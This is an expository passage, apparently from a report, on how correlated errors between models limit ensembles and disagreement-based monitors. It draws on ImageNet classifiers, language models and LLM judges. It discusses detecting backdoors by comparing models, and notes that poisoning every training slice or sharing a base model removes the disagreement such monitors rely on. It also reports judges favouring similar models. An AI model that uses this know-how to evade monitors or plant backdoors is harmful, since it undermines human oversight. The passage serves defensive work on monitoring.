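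This fits the earlier finding by Jiang and colleagues that networks trained on separate halves of a dataset disagreed only slightly more than networks trained on the same data. Once the seeds differ, a different random sample adds little further disagreement. Jain and Bates reweighted the examples without removing any, so their result may understate the effect of very small shards, and it does not cover skewed slices.

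The certificates that random shards provide are unaffected, since they do not depend on the sub-models making independent errors.

More variety does not necessarily improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs either. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) reports that ensemble diversity, however one measures it, contributes little to detecting such inputs, and that a single larger network can do as well. Detectron and similar methods train networks to disagree instead of relying on chance variety.

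### Different training data and methods

Larger changes in training make models' errors overlap less. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) studied 82 image classifiers on ImageNet, comparing a standard network, ResNet-50, with others that differed from it in random seed, settings, architecture, training method or data. In the main comparison, every model classified between 74% and 78% of the photographs correctly, so differences in accuracy could explain little of the drop in overlap.

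The table shows how often exactly one of the two models was right. The third column, calculated from these figures and the models' accuracy, gives the share of ResNet-50's errors that the second model also got wrong. The last column gives the accuracy of the two models' combined predictions.

| Second model | Only one right | ResNet-50's errors shared | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50, different seed | 8.5% | 82% | 77.3% |
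| SimCLR, different training method, same images | 12.8% | 74% | 78.4% |
| ViT-B/16, different architecture, same images | 14.7% | 73% | 78.9% |
| CLIP-S, different method and data | 16.9% | 66% | 80.4% |
| ALIGN, different method and data | 23.0% | 53% | 83.4% |
| Hypothetical model with independent errors | about 36% | about 24% | – |

A second model that differed from ResNet-50 only in its seed was wrong on about four fifths of the photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. For ALIGN, the share was about half, which is much lower but still more than twice what it would be if the two models' errors were independent. The "shared" column counts every photograph that both models got wrong, even if they chose different wrong classes, which can happen because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. An alarm that goes off when the models disagree would therefore catch somewhat more errors than the column implies.

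CLIP and ALIGN learned to match images with text from large separate collections, while ResNet-50 learned from ImageNet's labels. Because both the method and the data changed, we can't tell from these results how much the data contributed. One comparison suggests that more data is not enough to make errors differ more. ViT-S/16, a vision transformer, learned from a much larger version of ImageNet, but its errors differed from ResNet-50's on only 12.5% of photographs. The errors of ViT-B/16, which learned from the ordinary version, differed from ResNet-50's on a larger share.

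The kind of data probably matters. CLIP-S was better than ResNet-50 at recognizing man-made objects, while ResNet-50 was better with nature photographs. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that this is because CLIP's images were collected independently and in a very different way. Two models with the same architecture but different seeds showed no such specialization. Littlewood and Miller's model requires this pattern, in which different inputs are hard for each model. The result is encouraging for slices that differ by source or subject, although CLIP was trained on far more data than a typical slice would contain.

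### Disagreement that only reflects a weaker model

A model can disagree with another simply because it makes more mistakes. One of the ResNet-50 variants was trained with dropout of 0.7, which randomly switches off 70% of the affected units at each training step. Its accuracy was 74.5%, lower than the standard network's. When it was paired with a standard network, exactly one of the two was right on 10.6% of photographs, compared with 8.5% for two standard networks. Despite this apparent diversity, the mixed pair's combined accuracy was 76.9%, below the 77.3% of two standard networks.

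On about 4.4% of photographs, the weaker network was right and the standard one was wrong, compared with 4.3% for a second standard network. On 6.2%, the weaker network was wrong and the standard one was right, again compared with 4.3%. Nearly all the extra disagreements were therefore the weaker network's mistakes, so someone using it to check the standard network would investigate more alarms but find almost no more errors.

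A weaker model can be useful if it is different enough from the stronger one. One version of CLIP classified only 63% of the photographs correctly, but about 6.9% of all the photographs were ones it got right and ResNet-50 got wrong. Adding it to ResNet-50 improved accuracy. As a monitor, though, it would also raise false alarms on the roughly 20% of photographs that only ResNet-50 classified correctly.

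A negative covariance doesn't guarantee a good monitor either. Suppose method A produces sub-models that fail 20% of the time on a hard tenth of inputs and never on the rest, while method B produces sub-models that fail 30% of the time on the hard tenth and 50% of the time on the rest. The covariance is negative because A fails only on the inputs where B fails least. But two A sub-models are both wrong on only 0.4% of inputs, while an A sub-model and a B sub-model are both wrong on 0.6%. With two possible answers, the two A sub-models would disagree on 3.2% of inputs and the mixed pair on about 49%.

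Sub-models trained on very small shards often disagree because they have learned too little. To judge whether a second model adds useful variety, an operator can count how many of the first model's errors it avoids and how many new ones it makes. Both counts require labelled inputs.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models from different companies on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

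Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so using models from several companies doesn't guarantee independent answers.

Comparing two models' answers misses an error when both give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models each get 20% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 4% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%. If they are instead both wrong on 12% and match in 60% of those cases, they give the same wrong answer on 7.2%. Disagreement then reveals only 64% of the first model's errors, compared with 93% when errors are independent.

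One advantage of correlated errors is that they cause fewer false alarms when the aim is to find a hidden behaviour, so a real alarm is easier to notice. The two models in the example would disagree on about 21% of ordinary questions with correlated errors, compared with about 35% if their errors were independent. If only one model has a backdoor, the other should still differ from it on triggered inputs. The best pair for detecting a backdoor would agree on ordinary inputs, even when both are wrong, and differ only when the trigger is present.

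Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. Their score, called CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where expected agreement is what one would see from two models with the same accuracy but independent errors. Observed agreement takes into account the probabilities that the models assign to each option, as well as their final choices.

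Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% and give the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, the score is 0.42. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree.

Goel and colleagues found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. They also found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more when the two had complementary knowledge. More capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, comparing the strongest models is now less useful for catching their errors, even as people have come to rely on models to check one another.

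Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In the simplest statistical model, where every pair of judges is equally correlated, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21. Under that model, even 1,000 such judges would provide less information than five independent ones, so adding one judge with different weaknesses would help more than adding hundreds of similar ones.

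Language models have also revived interest in N-version programming. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made it much cheaper to write many programs to one specification. But if a single model writes all the programs, they resemble Eckhardt and Lee's random draws from one population, and many of them may fail on the same difficult parts of the specification. Programs from several models would be more varied, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest that they could still share mistakes.

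None of these measurements shows how often two models share a hidden behaviour, because the test questions are ordinary ones without triggers. Two models could make nearly independent errors on a public benchmark and still contain the same backdoor, or make almost identical errors while only one contains it. An operator has to know how the models were made to judge the risk of a shared hidden behaviour.

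### Where shared errors come from

Sub-models that share a base model can inherit errors from it that they will all make, however the fine-tuning data is divided. Suppose an inherited flaw makes every sub-model wrong on 1% of inputs, and each sub-model is independently wrong on 5% of the rest. Two sub-models are then both wrong on about 1.2% of inputs. With ten, the chance that they all err independently is negligible, but all ten are still wrong on the 1% affected by the flaw.

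Training each model from scratch avoids this problem, but the models may still learn from overlapping text. If ten websites supply one slice each, and eight of them have copied the same false statement, eight models may repeat it even though no web page appears in two slices. An operator could reduce the overlap by finding near-copies and putting each group into a single slice, but that wouldn't help with a misconception that many people have expressed independently in different ways.

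A shared training method can lead models to the same error even when they share no training examples. The misleading backgrounds in the bird experiment by Lee and colleagues, for example, would appear in every random shard. The comparison between ResNet-50 and SimCLR suggests that changing the method may help, but SimCLR still shared about three quarters of ResNet-50's errors.

If every slice is poisoned, the models lose the difference that the monitor relies on, as happened when Cretu and colleagues put the same attack into every three-hour stretch of network traffic. Different architectures may not help, because any model that learns the connection between the trigger and the attacker's answer will respond the same way. A model trained on data from before the attack could still disagree with the others, but the operator would have to keep a copy of that data and know that it predates the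 poison.
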